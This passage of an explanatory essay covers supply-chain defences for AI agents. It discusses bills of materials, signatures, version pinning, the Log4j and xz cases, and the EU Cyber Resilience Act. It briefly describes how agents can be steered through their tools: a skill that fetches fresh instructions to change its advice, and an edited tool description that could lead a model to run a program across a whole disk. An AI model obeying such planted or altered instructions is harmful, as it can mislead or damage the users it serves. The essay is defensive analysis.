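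The Act is about security, however, and neither hypothetical case involves an attack. A host company could comply fully with the Act and still face both situations.

### What a list, a signature and a pinned version prove

The Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to draw up a software bill of materials, which is a list of the components in a product. The list can show whether a product contains a component known to be vulnerable, but it isn't evidence that the product was built securely. It has to cover at least the top-level dependencies, meaning the ones the manufacturer chose directly, so it could omit a component like Log4j, which was often included several levels down. Regulators can ask to see the lists, but the Act protects the lists' confidentiality, so customers have no general right to check them.

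A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. The holder may still be careless or dishonest.

Pinning means telling software to use one particular version of a component, ideally by recording the file's digital fingerprint. A matching fingerprint shows that the file is the same one somebody chose earlier, though that person may never have looked inside it.

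These methods would have helped in different ways with the three attacks and flaws:

| | Log4j | xz | The copied email tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | Could have shown which products needed the fix | Could have shown who had the bad version, after Freund found the backdoor | Could have shown who had the bad version, after Koi found the extra line |
| Signature | No help, because the flawed file was genuine | No help, because an authorised maintainer made the release | Would have protected users who insisted on Postmark's own signature |
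| Pinned version | Would have kept the flaw in place until somebody changed the pin | Would have kept an older, clean version | Would have kept a version without the extra line, for anyone who installed it in the first two days |

Pinning blocks good updates as well as bad ones, so a company that pins its components needs someone to decide when to move to a newer version. One compromise is to wait before adopting new versions. The Hacker News reported the email attack before the end of September, so a host company that only connected to versions at least two weeks old would have avoided the bad one. The same rule would have failed with the xz backdoor, which went unnoticed for 33 days. Waiting also works only if someone else examines new versions in the meantime, as Koi did when its automated check found the extra line without a complaint from a victim.

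### Whether lists have changed outcomes

The best evidence from a real emergency, the Log4j vulnerability, is discouraging. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used bills of materials, and none reported having used them to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. The lists described components inconsistently and often lacked version information, which made them hard to search with software.

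Knowing what was installed did help. The Board found that the organisations with the best responses knew where they used Log4j and had a working process for managing their systems. With help from outside researchers, CISA also set up a public list of affected products, which responders found useful. So the problem seems to have been the component lists available in 2021 rather than the idea of having one. The Board recommended better tools for making and reading them. A larger test will come after December 2027, when manufacturers across the EU have to draw them up.

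### Why the transfer to agents is only partial

A complete bill of materials on the day the host company released the office assistant would have listed the model, the host application, its software packages and the function that searches the registry. The assistant hadn't yet connected the CV-ranking tool, so the list, though accurate, would have omitted it and been no use to the applicants.

Pinning has a similar problem, because a host company can't pin code that stays on the tool maker's server. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) reports that CISA's 2026 guide for federal agencies lists an advantage of open-source software: outsiders can review the code and rely less on a vendor's claims. Outsiders usually can't review a remote tool's code, so they have to rely more on what the tool maker says about it.

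A host company could avoid this problem by accepting only tools it can download and run itself, as Docker does with servers in its catalogue. A pin would then lock the actual code. But some makers would refuse to hand over their code, perhaps including the CV-ranking company, whose whole business is its scoring method. Other tools have to stay remote because they depend on live records, such as a bank balance.

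Even a pinned file can bring in new instructions. The money-radar skill fetched its list of products afresh each time, so its publisher could change the advice without changing the skill. The skill's fingerprint would still match even if the agent began recommending different banks. Unit 42 suggests monitoring where a skill sends and fetches data and comparing this with its documentation. A stricter host could block every connection that the documentation doesn't mention, but that would not have been enough for money-radar, because its instructions openly told the agent to fetch the list. Someone would have had to read those instructions and ask why an adviser needed to do that.

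Rewording a tool's description can change what an AI agent does with the tool, which has no close equivalent in ordinary software. Suppose the hobbyist in the home example had originally written "Use only on a folder of downloads" in the description and later cut that sentence for brevity. The code and its fingerprint would be unchanged, but a model reading the new description might well run the program on the whole disk. A host company therefore needs to pin the description along with the code, and treat a change in either as a new tool. A fingerprint of the description only shows that the words have changed, so a person or another model still has to judge whether the change matters.

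### Lists made while the agent runs

Several researchers have proposed bills of materials designed for agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) would add the model's weights (the numbers set during training), the data used to adjust the model, and the agent's standing instructions, initial memory and tool servers. These items cover most of what shapes an agent's behaviour. But the proposal is still a specification without a working prototype, and no standards body has adopted it.

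Tools that list the components of AI systems already exist, but they leave out a lot. *AgentFlow* (2026) compares several and finds that they mostly produce inventories. One listed 971 components, including agents, models and prompts, but did not record which agent used which component. Another listed 3,615 entries, mainly models and software packages, but no agents or tools. The missing links matter because a calendar tool and a payroll database can each be harmless until the same agent can use both. AgentFlow's own method recovers many more of these links, but it analyses an agent's code without running it, so it can't list tools that the agent discovers later.

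*Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) comes closer to what runtime assembly requires. It proposes a separate record for each run, showing which skills the agent used, their sources and versions, and how they called on one another. Some systems already record parts of this. Snowflake, a data company, records the skill its agents select along with the input and the result, and other systems store fingerprints of a skill's documentation. The paper proposes joining such records through shared identifiers. In the office example, the record would be made on the day the agent ran and would list the CV-ranking tool.

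The paper acknowledges that collecting and matching these records costs more as they become more precise. The host company could reasonably keep full records for runs that affect other people or delete things, and much less detailed ones for an agent that checks the weather. But it would have to choose before the run, when it may not know what the agent will do. A simple solution is to start keeping full records as soon as the agent connects a tool that can write, delete or send anything.

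*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) has gone furthest in testing the idea, using three AI agents to keep the list of components current. One reconstructs the software environment, another watches for components that appear or change during a run, and the third assesses whether a known flaw is dangerous in that setting. In tests on data-analysis tasks, the system captured components used at runtime better than established methods did, with little computing overhead. The tests measured the quality of the list and don't show whether anybody would have prevented an accident by reading it. The assessments of flaws also come from an AI agent, so a company that relied on them would need some way to check them.

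Signing could be more useful for agents than it was for xz if the signature covers more than the code. A tool maker could sign the description, the permissions the tool needs and the outside addresses it contacts as one package. The host would then refuse any tool whose behaviour went beyond what its maker had signed. A dishonest maker could still sign a false description, but an injured person would then have a specific false statement signed with the maker's key, which the users of the copied email tool did not have.

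Somebody also has to pay for examining these tools. The Cyber Resilience Act allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestations for free and open-source software, and the companies that use a component, as well as its author, could pay for them. Twenty host companies could share the cost of checking a popular file tool and all rely on the result until the next version came out.
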